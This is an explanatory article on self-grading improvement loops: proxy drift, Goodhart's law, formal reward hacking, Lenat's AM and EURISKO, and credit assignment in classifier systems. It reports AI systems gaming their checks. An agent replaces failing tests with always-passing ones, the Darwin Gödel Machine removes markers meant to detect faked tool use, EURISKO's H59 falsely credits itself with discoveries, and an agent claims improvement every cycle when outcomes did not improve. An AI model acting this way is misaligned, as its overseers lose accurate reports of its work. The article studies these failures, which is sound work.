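# How self-improvement loops that grade their own progress drift from intended goals

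## How a self-grading improvement loop works and where it can go wrong

In a self-grading improvement loop, a computer system proposes changes to itself, scores each change automatically and keeps the ones that score well. It may change a set of rules, a program's source code, the design of a neural network, the weights of a language model (the numbers that training adjusts) or the written instructions around the model. Research on such loops goes back at least to the 1970s and has grown very fast lately. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) collected 1,250 papers posted since 2024. Of these, 74% dated from 2026, though their search favoured recent work. They define self-improvement as a system taking part in producing a better version of itself or its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better".

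Most of the trouble starts because people want the system to improve at something, but the loop measures progress only by a number. If changes raise the number without serving the purpose, the system drifts away from its goal. Progress reports still look good because they consist of the same number.

### The parts of the loop

The proposer generates candidate changes. It can be as crude as random mutation or as elaborate as a language model with instructions to improve a piece of code. The evaluator gives each candidate a score or verdict, perhaps by running a test suite, perhaps by asking another model for a grade. An acceptance rule then decides from the score whether the change stays. Usually the candidate has to beat the incumbent, which is the current version of the system. Many loops also keep an archive of earlier versions, so that the proposer can go back to an old one when the newest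 leads nowhere. One cycle runs like this:

```
parent    = pick a version from the archive    # often the incumbent
candidate = proposer(parent, earlier results)
if evaluator(candidate) > evaluator(incumbent):    # acceptance rule
    add candidate to the archive
    incumbent = candidate
```

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting patches without testing them. The proposer drafts an instruction telling the agent to run tests before submitting. The evaluator then tries the revised agent on coding tasks reserved for evaluation. If the revision passes, the instruction stays and affects every later task.

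### Score and value

Write A for a version of the system, V(A) for how well it serves the intended goal, and S(A) for its measured score. S is the proxy, the number that stands in for the goal. V rarely has an exact measurement, and researchers estimate it from independent tests, expert review or results in the world, all of which have faults of their own. Drift is the growth of the gap between the two over accepted changes:

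drift after n accepted changes = [S(Aₙ) − V(Aₙ)] − [S(A₀) − V(A₀)]

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses the same difference, which it calls the "signed proxy gap", and adds two cautions. S and V must be on the same scale for the subtraction to mean anything. Also, a constant error is harmless, because an evaluator that adds ten points to every candidate still ranks them all correctly, so the loop picks the same winners. This is why the starting gap is subtracted.

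Wahi also reports a production case in which a changed prompt raised the rate at which a judge model approved a system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. This is reward hacking, a rise in the proxy without a matching gain in the goal. Drift can occur without any loss in V, since the gap also grows when V rises more slowly than S. It is worse when S rises and V falls.

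### What sets these loops apart from ordinary optimisation

Flawed measures also cause trouble outside computing. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once officials use it to control the economy. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind it, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system out of the range where the correlation held. In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends.

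All of that applies to a fixed optimiser working against a fixed measure. A self-grading loop adds repetition, because each accepted change becomes the base of the next. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which studies robot and driving systems that retrain on their own experience, points out that the version a loop keeps also collects the data for the next round. A version accepted by mistake therefore affects what the next one is trained on.

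Repeated updates can do damage even when each accepted update follows the acceptance rule. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Self-Improvement Problem* with an example of six tasks and an evaluator that gives each task a time limit. The starting program solves all six tasks, but too slowly to meet the limits. Each update makes the program fast on one task but unable to solve another.

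| Version | Solved within the limit (S) | Solved at all (V) | S − V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The score rises every time, so the acceptance rule passes every update, but the program ends up half as good as it began. Because the final score is exactly right, an audit of the final version alone would find nothing wrong, so drift has to be defined over the whole run. The proof involves no cheating and no adversary. It shows that a sound check on each step does not rule out such chains of updates, but not how often real proposers produce them.

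The other difference is that a change may reach the machinery of improvement. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, put the process in one line:

X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = I⁽ᵏ⁾(X⁽ᵏ⁾; Φ⁽ᵏ⁾)

Here X is the thing being revised, Φ is the feedback, and I is the "improver", Pu and colleagues' term for whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. The improver also has a version number because X can be the improver itself. In their example, the coding agent could revise its instructions, the rule that selects its training examples, or the procedure that revises such rules. Only revising the procedure changes how the agent will look for rules from then on. Pu and colleagues warn that when revisions extend to the evaluation criteria, a higher score may reflect a change in what the loop measures.

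*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) notes that the standard guarantees for learning systems assume a task stream and an evaluator fixed independently of the learner. A system that generates its own data, evaluator, components and search space breaks those assumptions. The paper calls this the "endogenous-loop failure mode". It adds that when a theorem's assumptions fail, its conclusion is no longer guaranteed but may still be true.

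### How the score and the goal separate

The simplest way for the loop to go wrong is for its evaluator to leave out something that matters. For example, if an evaluator counts passing tests but ignores running time, the loop will accept a patch that passes one more test but takes ten times as long. The test conditions can also be incomplete. Huang and colleagues divide false gains into judge error, where the evaluator misjudges what it observes, and a transfer gap, where a real gain on the loop's own data does not carry over to other conditions. In one set of their driving experiments, a judge with no error on the loop's data would still have kept 8 of 15 policies that drove worse in Boston, a city the loop never trained on.

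A loop can also promote a candidate that was merely lucky. Suppose twenty candidates are all exactly as good as the current system, each solving 70% of tasks in the long run, and the evaluator tests each one on a separate random set of 100 tasks. Chance moves a typical score by four or five points, and the best of the twenty will score near 79%. Accepting that candidate is a false promotion, because it is no better than the system it replaces. The harm done by this kind of selection depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. If the error follows a normal distribution, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. If extreme errors are common enough (a power-law tail thicker than the goal's own), then among the top scorers a higher score goes with a lower true value.

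A score may also cover too short a period. Suppose an evaluator measures only today's work. An agent that deletes its long-term notes could score better because it has less to read and finishes sooner, but it would repeat old mistakes next month.

In the remaining cases, the evaluator is no longer independent of the system it evaluates. An agent with write access to its test files can replace a failing test with one that always passes. The loop keeps this tampering as it would any other change that raises the score. EURISKO, a discovery program of the early 1980s, produced a rule that assigned itself credit for other rules' discoveries. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent of 2025, removed the markers its evaluator used to detect faked tool use.

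A system can also judge its own work without tampering with anything. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language-model agent revised a product over 54 cycles and reported an improvement after every one. In 56% of the cycles, the measured effect on simulated users was zero or negative. Because the agent's verdict never varied, it gave no information about which changes helped, and a loop that relied on it would accept every change.

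### When a proxy can rank two versions the wrong way round

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the problem. The definition compares policies, which are rules for how a system acts in each situation. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if they rank any two policies in the set in opposite orders. Otherwise the proxy is unhackable, which in the notation used here means that the set contains no A and B with S(B) > S(A) and V(B) < V(A). An unhackable proxy may still score two policies equally when the true reward ranks one above the other.

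Their example is a robot that cleans a three-room house, where each cleaned room is worth one point to the owner. Three of the robot's possible policies are enough to show the effect.

| Policy | True value V | Proxy 1: pays for the attic only | Proxy 2: pays for attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C: all three rooms | 3 | 1 | 2 |

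Proxy 1 ranks A above B, but the owner would prefer B. A loop whose incumbent is B would accept A and lose a room. It would then stay at A, because C only ties with A and a new policy must score higher to be accepted. Proxy 2 also leaves something out, but it never reverses the owner's ranking of any pair, so it is unhackable on these policies.

That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. If it flips a weighted coin and cleans the whole house with probability 7/12 and nothing otherwise, it earns on average 1.75 in true value and about 1.17 on proxy 2. Policy B earns 2 and 1, so proxy 2 ranks the coin-flipping policy above B even though its true value is lower. B is two thirds of the way from the worst policy to the best in true value, but only halfway on the proxy. Whenever a policy's two positions differ like this, some random mix of the worst and best policies falls between them,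 and the proxy ranks that mix and the policy in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value.

For a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, provided the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added this small condition. A real loop tries only finitely many candidates, but its designer can't use the proof to build such a proxy, because the proof constructs it from the true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy does not have.

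The definition is strict. One reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, even if no search would reach it, and Skalse and colleagues themselves say that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser test, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. For a self-grading loop, the natural base policy is the starting version. By that test, a loop whose true reward rises, then loses most of its gains but still ends slightly above its start has not hacked its reward, although it has plainly drifted.

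### Evaluators inside and outside the loop

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) places the proxy in a single component, the evaluator, and treats reward hacking as a property of that component rather than of the agents. This simplification is useful as long as the evaluator stays separate, but in self-grading loops it often doesn't. Evaluators range from fully outside the loop to fully inside it, and an evaluator's position matters in every case that follows.

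The most independent evaluator is one whose data, settings and schedule the proposer can neither read nor change. *CARE* (2026), a production system for customer-service agents, comes close to this. An external model diagnoses the agent's failures and a person approves each new version, which is meant to prevent a model from reinforcing its own errors by diagnosing itself. Fixed tests that the proposer can read and tune to are less independent, followed by learned judges that the loop retrains on its own data, and then the system's own verdict on its work. The least independent evaluator is one that the system can rewrite.

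Whether an evaluator sits inside or outside the loop is a separate matter from how good it is. Chen and colleagues rank evaluation signals from formal proof checkers, the strongest, down to a model's unaided self-assessment, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement tracks this ranking. But even a proof checker is unreliable if the agent can edit it. Park and Choi tested whether a better evaluator can work from inside the loop. They kept the agent the same and gave the loop a stronger judge, which read the full product text, every change and its own past verdicts, but had no access to the simulated users. Of the changes this judge accepted, 44% made the real outcome worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On a task where the text showed whether the work had succeeded, the same judge made no false acceptances. This was a pilot with one agent, but the contrast suggests that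 an evaluator inside the loop can be good enough when it has all the information needed to judge success.

Huang and colleagues also found mixed results. They ran the same loops twice, once with the loop's own judge deciding and once with a sealed outside judge. In a driving loop built to improve, the policy started at 0.638 on a standard driving score and reached 0.649 under its own critic and 0.674 under the sealed judge. In robot manipulation, where the loop's data and the sealed tests came from the same distribution, the loop's own judge did about as well as the sealed one. Success rates rose by an average of 0.21 under the loop's own classifier and 0.18 under the sealed judge. On starting positions new to both, the gains shrank to 0.02 and 0.06, respectively.

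## AM and EURISKO, and the rule that took credit for other rules' work

In the 1970s and early 1980s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote two programs that judged their own discoveries. AM explored elementary mathematics with a fixed set of rules. Its successor, EURISKO, could also revise the rules, including the ones that decided what was worth pursuing. AM's standards worked poorly once it moved into new areas. In EURISKO, one rule rose almost to the top of the ratings by adding its name to other rules' discoveries.

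### How AM decided what was interesting

AM began with 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and set union. In his doctoral thesis, *AM*, Lenat (1976) describes each concept as a data structure with about 25 slots, including its definition, examples, generalisations and a slot called Worth for how valuable it was. Most slots were blank at the start. AM used about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide which blank to work on, how to fill it in, when to define a new concept and how interesting each concept was.

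AM kept a list of possible tasks, called the agenda, with the reasons for doing each one. A typical task was to find examples of some concept. AM took the task with the best reasons, looked up the heuristics that applied and ran them, which filled in slots in its concepts, created new concepts and added tasks to the agenda. Lenat pointed out in *The Nature of Heuristics* (1980) that AM started with over 100 concepts, each with about 20 slots to fill in, so it had some 2,000 small tasks to choose from before it had created anything.

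AM's heuristics both proposed concepts and rated them. One proposed giving a function of two arguments the same input twice, which turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. Another rated an operation as more interesting if its results were the same kind of thing as its inputs. Lenat had written down features that useful concepts tend to have, and AM looked for those features. Neither heuristic measured whether mathematicians would have any use for a concept.

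One of AM's heuristics recommends looking at the inputs that push a function to an extreme. For the function that lists a number's divisors, that means numbers with very few of them. Among the numbers from 1 to 1,000, none has zero divisors and only 1 has one, so those groups are too small to be interesting. The numbers with three divisors are all perfect squares (9 has 1, 3 and 9), and their square roots all have exactly two divisors, which makes them primes. AM got from sets to natural numbers, arithmetic and primes by steps like these. It also conjectured that every number has a unique prime factorisation, though Lenat had not designed it to prove anything.

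### Why AM ran dry

George Johnson, a journalist who interviewed Lenat, reported in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that AM's results began to get worse after its first 200 discoveries. The share of good concepts, which Lenat called the hit rate, fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. AM started defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat judged which concepts were good, and AM had no access to his judgments. Its own rules kept producing more concepts like these.

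Lenat's first explanation was that AM had moved beyond the subject its heuristics were written for. When AM studied pairs of primes that differ by two, it had no rules about such pairs, so it searched more general concepts, going back through primes, divisors, multiplication and addition to set union before it found any. Those rules could be harmful in the new setting. One said that if a test rarely comes out true, AM should define a looser version of it. This worked very well in set theory, where AM found few examples of equal sets, loosened equality to "has the same length", and so took a step towards the idea of number. Lenat called the same rule "worse than useless" in number theory. This is a case of extremal Goodhart in which AM's own progress took it outside the range where its standards worked.

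Lenat later gave a different explanation. AM stored each concept's definition as a small LISP program that checked whether something was an example of the concept, and it invented new concepts by changing this code. For instance, the code for "set of sets" tests whether a thing is a set and whether all its elements are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat argued that this worked so often because LISP and mathematics are closely related, so useful mathematical ideas tend to have short LISP definitions, and a small change to one has a fair chance of producing another. But AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to code that long rarely produce anything meaningful, so Lenat wrote that AM's success, seen this way, looked "much more like a fluke".

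The two explanations are compatible, but they call for different repairs. AM needed new heuristics if the old ones were at fault, and a new language for writing down concepts if the definitions had outgrown the method. Lenat tried adding some heuristics for the new material, but Johnson reports that the hit rate rose only slightly. That is some evidence that heuristics weren't the whole problem, though adding a few is a weak test.

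### The argument over what AM had shown

If AM worked because of LISP, then Lenat had at first credited the wrong part of his program. Critics thought his reports made it hard to tell which part deserved the credit. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". They used the program as an example of a wider habit in artificial intelligence research of building large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which left others little to build on.

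Even simple facts about AM vary from one account to another. Lenat's thesis lists 250 heuristics, his 1980 paper lists 243, and *Overview of EURISKO* (1981), by his Stanford colleague Greiner, lists 350. The conflicting accounts of the geometry experiment are more troubling. Lenat tested AM on a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, and the thesis reports that it was almost as productive there as in its original field. Four years later, in his account of how heuristics go stale, Lenat wrote that AM soon began to thrash on geometry and that only specific geometry heuristics would have prevented the collapse. Perhaps AM did well for a while and then got stuck, but Lenat first used the experiment as evidence that AM was general and later used it to argue the opposite.

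The reply came directly after the critique in the same issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown still described the heuristics as AM's source of power, and its failure to find new ones as its apparent limit. They also discussed where the meaning of AM's concepts resides and gave a central role to how concepts are written down, which concedes a good deal to the critique. A reader who sees "prime numbers" in the output thinks of everything a mathematician knows about primes, while the program has a few lines of code.

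*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) gives the clearest example of the problem. Ken Haase, then at MIT, had partly rebuilt AM and EURISKO, and he traced how AM arrived at numbers. A heuristic called CANONIZE, which AM used exactly once, took two tests, one for whether lists are equal and one for whether they have the same size. It then looked for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same size would become equal. It did this by replacing every element with the symbol T, so any list of three things became T, T, T. Lenat named these rows of Ts "Numbers". Haase objected that AM had produced tokens, and that Lenat had supplied the connection between a token and the idea of a quantity. CANONIZE also recognised only a handful of simple changes to lists and couldn't work on its own results.

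Haase did not think this made AM worthless, and he built his own discovery program on what he had learned. But his example makes the 62.5% look less solid, because when the same person names a concept and judges it, the name may influence the judgment. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) draws the lesson that an observer's impression of novelty is not enough, and that researchers should remove parts of a system and measure what is lost. The thesis describes experiments of this kind, in which AM kept working after many kinds of "de-tuning", but they didn't settle why it worked. In October 1987 Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures.

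### EURISKO's rules could edit one another

Lenat followed AM with EURISKO. If AM had failed for lack of new heuristics, the new program could treat heuristics as another subject to explore, and use the rules for improving concepts to improve rules as well. The first results were terrible because some heuristics ran to more than a page of LISP, and small changes to them nearly always produced junk, as they had with AM's longest definitions. Over six years Lenat broke the rules up into dozens of specialised slots, including one for a quick check of whether a rule might be relevant, another for the full check, and others for particular kinds of action. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce valid rules.

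EURISKO stored everything as "units", which were frames with slots, like AM's concepts. Spaceship weapons, heuristics, types of slot and the loop that chose the next task were all units. Lenat deliberately made no distinction between rules and rules about rules. The program could in principle revise any part of itself, but Lenat reported that its attempts to modify its own control code always caused bugs, and Greiner wrote in 1981 that the user still made almost all the significant changes.

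Each unit could carry two ratings on a scale from 0 to 1000. Worth was the value of the thing the unit described, and MyWorth was how useful the unit itself had been to EURISKO as data. Lenat's example is the energy gun, a weapon from a war game that EURISKO played.

| Rating | What it measured | Start | Later | Why it fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | How useful energy guns are on a ship | 500 | 100 | Ships with enough armour were immune to them |
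| MyWorth | How useful the unit was to the program | 500 | 400 | Attempts to draw analogies with other weapons led nowhere |

The energy gun also led EURISKO to draw the wrong lesson from a correct result. Ships with energy guns kept losing, mainly because of armour. But energy guns also can't hit anything at long range, and EURISKO inferred that a weapon useless at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought this was good advice anyway, but it came from an error in credit assignment, the problem of deciding how much credit or blame each part of a system deserves for a result.

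For heuristics, the two ratings must have been hard to keep apart, because a heuristic's only value is how well it serves the program. Lenat mentions that very general methods such as trial and error had low Worths because few of them had ever produced a useful result. EURISKO also used Worth to choose between heuristics, running the one with the higher Worth when other things were equal.

### How H59 reached the top

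One of the first heuristics that EURISKO synthesised, H59, quickly reached a Worth of nearly 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not work out what was so good about it. After watching it closely, they saw that whenever a new conjecture received a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Lenat gives no formula for how credit reached a rule, but his remarks on the general methods suggest how the trick paid off:

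1. Another heuristic produces a conjecture, and EURISKO rates it highly.
2. H59 runs and enters itself as one of the discoverers.
3. EURISKO credits the listed discoverers with a valuable result, so H59's Worth goes up.
4. A higher Worth gives H59 priority over other rules, so it has more chances to run.

H59 changed only the record of which rule had found each conjecture, so the conjectures' ratings could all have been correct. This was tampering, but inspecting the conjectures would not have revealed it. The immediate effects were wasted running time and a misleading entry at the top of the table. The false record of success also risked producing more rules like H59, because EURISKO had a heuristic that recommended generalising whatever had succeeded many times.

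Lenat doesn't explain how EURISKO came to write H59, but the program would not have needed to understand the rating system to do it. EURISKO generated many variations on rules that write things into slots, and any variant that happened to write its own name into the right slot would have risen in the ratings. *Beyond Fixed Representations* calls such heuristics parasitic because they capture "the very criterion that scored them".

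In Johnson's version, the heuristic searched the pool of existing new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its name in their "My Creator" slots, whereas Lenat's rule acted on conjectures as they were made. Johnson doesn't use the name H59 or give a final rating, and says only that the Worth kept rising. He may have been simplifying, or describing a variant, since Lenat says that this general kind of cheating was particularly hard to prevent. Both accounts describe the same mechanism, but they leave it unclear which records the rule altered.

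### The protected level

EURISKO's rules had full access to its code, so a rule could change any check added to catch false claims of discovery. Lenat settled on a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify, even though the program was meant to leave everything open to revision. This was an early version of a safeguard that became relevant again decades later, when coding agents removed the detectors meant to catch them.

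It's hard to say how well the protected level worked, because Lenat doesn't list what it contained or report any test of it. H59, as Lenat describes it, wrote a false entry in a record that rules were allowed to write to, and did not rewrite any code. Locking the code that calculates credit would not stop that, so long as any rule could still add itself to the list of discoverers. The program would have to fill in the list itself, from its own log of which rule had been running. The protected level may have done this. Even then, someone would still have to decide how much credit each of several genuine contributors deserves, a question that other researchers tried to answer with markets in which rules pay one another.

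### Mistakes that EURISKO corrected

Another rule came out of what Lenat called a "daring but ill-advised experiment". EURISKO wrote a rule that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. The rule applied to itself, and EURISKO happened to delete it early, which ended the problem. Lenat attributed this to luck. If the rule had come up late in the order, EURISKO could have deleted most of what it had learned before reaching it.

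H12 is a more encouraging case. EURISKO had often used this rule successfully, so it tried to generalise it. The quick check for whether H12 might be relevant was a list of conditions joined by AND, and EURISKO replaced the AND with OR. The new version passed the quick check much more often, but it passed the full check no more often than before and saved no time. EURISKO detected this and deleted the new version.

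EURISKO then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One banned replacing AND with OR in a condition, another banned generalising the quick check, and a third banned changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these were bound to be too sweeping, so EURISKO gave each rule only some chance of being followed and recorded how it performed. It eventually made the rule about AND and OR permanent, along with a variant of the one about the quick check.

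H59 and the altered H12 both looked better on one measure without becoming more useful. EURISKO caught the H12 variant because the change had not affected a second measure, the full relevance check. Lenat describes only one measure of who had discovered a conjecture, the list of names, and H59 could write to that list.

EURISKO also lacked a second measure when it worked on its own LISP code. LISP has two common tests for sameness. EQ tests whether two things are the same object in memory, and EQUAL tests whether they have the same contents. EQ is faster, and EURISKO had a heuristic for replacing one function with another that could "often" do the same job with fewer resources. It went through its own code replacing EQUAL with EQ. This occasionally improved the code, but most of the replacements introduced bugs because the program needed the right answer every time. The time saved was easy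 to measure, and the heuristic did not require a check that the code still worked.

### Two victories at Traveller

EURISKO's best-known success came in the war game Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, where the score was much harder to fake. Each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships and then fights the other players' fleets. A fleet can have up to 100 ships, each requiring about 50 design decisions, and the rules fill more than 100 pages. Lenat, who had never played the game before the 1981 event, entered EURISKO in the American national tournaments of 1981 and 1982 and won both.

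Lenat typed in 146 units describing the game, and EURISKO played simulated battles against itself, each lasting between 2 and 30 minutes. After each battle it compared the two fleets and wrote several general rules that could each explain the win. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and had them fight each other. When fleet A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, it kept all the rules involved at a lower worth and tried something very different. Johnson put the total at about 10,000 battles, and Lenat put the computing time at 1,300 hours.

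The search began with a fleet of about twenty large ships, each carrying one huge gun. The game's designers had reached a similar answer through their own computer analysis, and most human entrants brought similar fleets. EURISKO ended up with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small weapons. In a typical battle, it lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost 5. After four exchanges, it had 46 ships left and its opponent had one.

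EURISKO also found a use for a ship that hardly fought, a tiny and very agile lifeboat. In one simulated battle, nothing could hit the lifeboat, and it was the last survivor of a losing fleet. EURISKO made such a ship a standard part of its fleet, and then designed another ship solely to destroy enemy lifeboats. In the 1981 final, Lenat explained to his opponent that if EURISKO was losing, it could leave the lifeboat in front, withdraw everything else for repairs and start the battle again, as many times as needed. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

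Many of the winning ideas used loopholes. In the game, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat acknowledged that most of the discoveries exploited details of the rules and that few would apply to real naval design. He didn't mind, because his goal was to win the tournament.

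Whether this was reward hacking depends on the goal. The simulated battles were an excellent proxy for winning the tournament, because the simulator and the tournament used the same rules, including the loopholes. If the goal had been to learn to design warships, the same search with the same scores would have been a clear case of reward hacking, since each victory would have pushed the fleet further from anything useful at sea. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) makes the general point with a simulator built on Newton's physics, in which a program could run any number of experiments and would only ever rediscover Newton's laws.

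The organisers changed the rules for 1982. One change banned repairs, which made the lifeboat nearly worthless, and many of EURISKO's specific designs were now useless or illegal. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out only a week or so before the contest, and that in the first year this would have been too little time to find a winning fleet. But some of EURISKO's general rules still applied, including the rule that the best choice is usually close to an extreme without quite reaching it. EURISKO's fleet won again, this time with most of its ships very fast and unarmoured, the opposite of the year before. According to Lenat, the organisers then told him they would end the tournaments if he won a third time, so he stopped competing.

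Lenat played a large part in these wins. Each morning he went through the night's results, removed heuristics that he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those that he "understood and liked". He credited the victory about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and added that neither could have won alone. He said that the program came up with all the innovative designs, and that he recognised some of their value and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of time. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) cites computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 argument that systems like EURISKO depended heavily on the user as an outside evaluator who pruned unproductive drift by hand.

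The tournaments were a fair outside test of the fleets, but they were much weaker evidence of how EURISKO would have done on its own. Lenat reports no run without his daily pruning, and the 60/40 split is only his impression. EURISKO's results elsewhere were uneven. In mathematics, it examined another thousand concepts over about 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting, and people later confirmed that judgement. But it found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, which Lenat had hoped for when he started the project.

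### The evidence, and the recovered code

Nearly all of this comes from Lenat. The tournament wins are the best supported part, because opponents and organisers saw them and a gaming magazine published the 1981 results with the full fleet design. The hit rates are Lenat's own judgements. H59 is described in one paragraph of a 38-page paper, with no listing of the rule and no log of its rising Worth. Johnson's article adds detail but is hardly independent, because he relied on Lenat's papers and interviews with him. But the story is unflattering to Lenat's program, and he had no obvious reason to invent it.

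For decades nobody could check, because Lenat had kept EURISKO's code to himself and later said he had no copies. In November 2023, after his death, a programmer searched an online archive of old Stanford files for some file names mentioned in the AM thesis. As White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives*, the search turned up Lenat's whole directory, which had been password-protected while he was alive. It contained AM, EURISKO and files related to Traveller. Another programmer, seveno4, has since published *EURISKO*, a version of the program that runs on a revived system for Interlisp, the dialect of LISP that Lenat used.

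Neither of them reports a rerun of the Traveller search or a reappearance of H59. A rerun would not be simple, because EURISKO wrote H59 during a run, so the rule may not be in the saved files, and a new run would lack Lenat's daily interventions. But old code can be informative even without an exact repeat. *Executable Archaeology* (2026) describes the results of rerunning the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that searched for proofs in logic. The published version could find the steps of a proof and recognise that it had one, but it could not assemble the proof and print it. The old listings also contained bugs, and some of the behaviour of the language used for a later version was undocumented. EURISKO's code might similarly show how a heuristic gained its Worth, and whether the protected level covered the list of discoverers.

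## Sharing credit among learned rules in classifier systems and artificial economies

EURISKO's rule H59 raised its rating by adding its name to a list of discoverers, without giving anything up. John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, instead made rules pay for the chance to act. In his learning classifier systems, which date from the 1970s, a population of simple rules competes to respond to each situation. A genetic algorithm proposes new rules by recombining and randomly changing successful ones. The evaluator is a running account of what each rule has earned.

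### Strength, bids and the bucket brigade

A patent on the design, *Adaptive computing system capable of learning and discovery*, calls these rules classifiers. Each has a condition that specifies which binary messages it responds to and an action that posts a new message. For example, the rule 1#0 → 011 responds to both 100 and 110, because # matches either digit, and posts 011 for other rules to respond to. A rule with more # signs is more general. Each rule also has a strength, which the patent describes as a measure of its past usefulness in reaching a goal.

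Every rule that matches the current situation bids a fixed share of its strength. The winner acts and pays its bid to the rule or rules that set up the situation. Holland called this the bucket brigade, because credit moves back from rule to rule like buckets along a line of people. In its simplest form, a winner's strength changes like this:

new S = S − cS + P + R

Here S is the rule's strength, c is the share it bids, P is what the next winner pays it, and R is any reward from outside. Suppose c is 0.1. Rule B has a strength of 2,000 and bids 200, which beats rule C's bid of 150. B pays this to rule A, which posted the message that B responded to. B's action brings no reward, but it lets rule D, with a strength of 3,000, win the next round with a bid of 300. B receives the 300 and ends up with a strength of 2,000 − 200 + 300 + 0 = 2,100. If D's action then earns a reward of 1,000, D's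 strength rises to 3,700, and next time it will pay B 370.

B gained without receiving a reward itself because it led to a situation worth more than it had paid. Over many rounds, a rule's strength settles where its bid equals its average income. This can take a long time because a reward's effect moves back only one link per run. *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* (Grefenstette, 1988) studied the problem that arises when long sequences of rules fire between rewards. Another patent, *Method of controlling a classifier system*, proposes creating extra rules to carry payments back faster.

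### Rules that gain strength without helping

Suppose two situations come up equally often. One rule matches both and recommends the same action, which earns 1,000 in the first and 0 in the second. Its average income is 500, so it bids about 500 in both. A second rule matches only the second situation and recommends the right action there, which earns 300. It bids 300 and loses. The system averages 500 per round, when it could average 650 by using the right rule in each situation. The genetic algorithm then makes this worse by copying strong rules and deleting weak ones.

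Making the first situation rarer doesn't fully solve this. If the second comes up four times as often, the general rule averages only 200 and the other rule starts to outbid it. But a rule pays its bid only when it acts, so the general rule now pays only in the first situation, where it earns 1,000 each time, and it soon bids more than 300 again. If rules bid a tenth of their strength, the general rule would still win the second situation about half the time.

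In *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers*, Kovacs, Worthy and Spears call such rules the "Achilles' heel" of traditional classifier systems and show that they depend on the reward function. In the example, the right action is worth 1,000 in one situation and 300 in the other. If it were worth 1,000 in both, the general rule would still average 500 but would lose to a rival bidding 1,000. Designers can't always even out the rewards, though. In *Strength or Accuracy?*, Kovacs, Lanzi and colleagues (2000) say that any non-trivial task with several steps is inherently uneven in this way. If each step of delay takes 10% off a reward's value, a reward of 1,000 is worth only 349 ten steps earlier. A rule that is right near the goal but wrong far from it can therefore outbid the correct rule in situations far from the goal.

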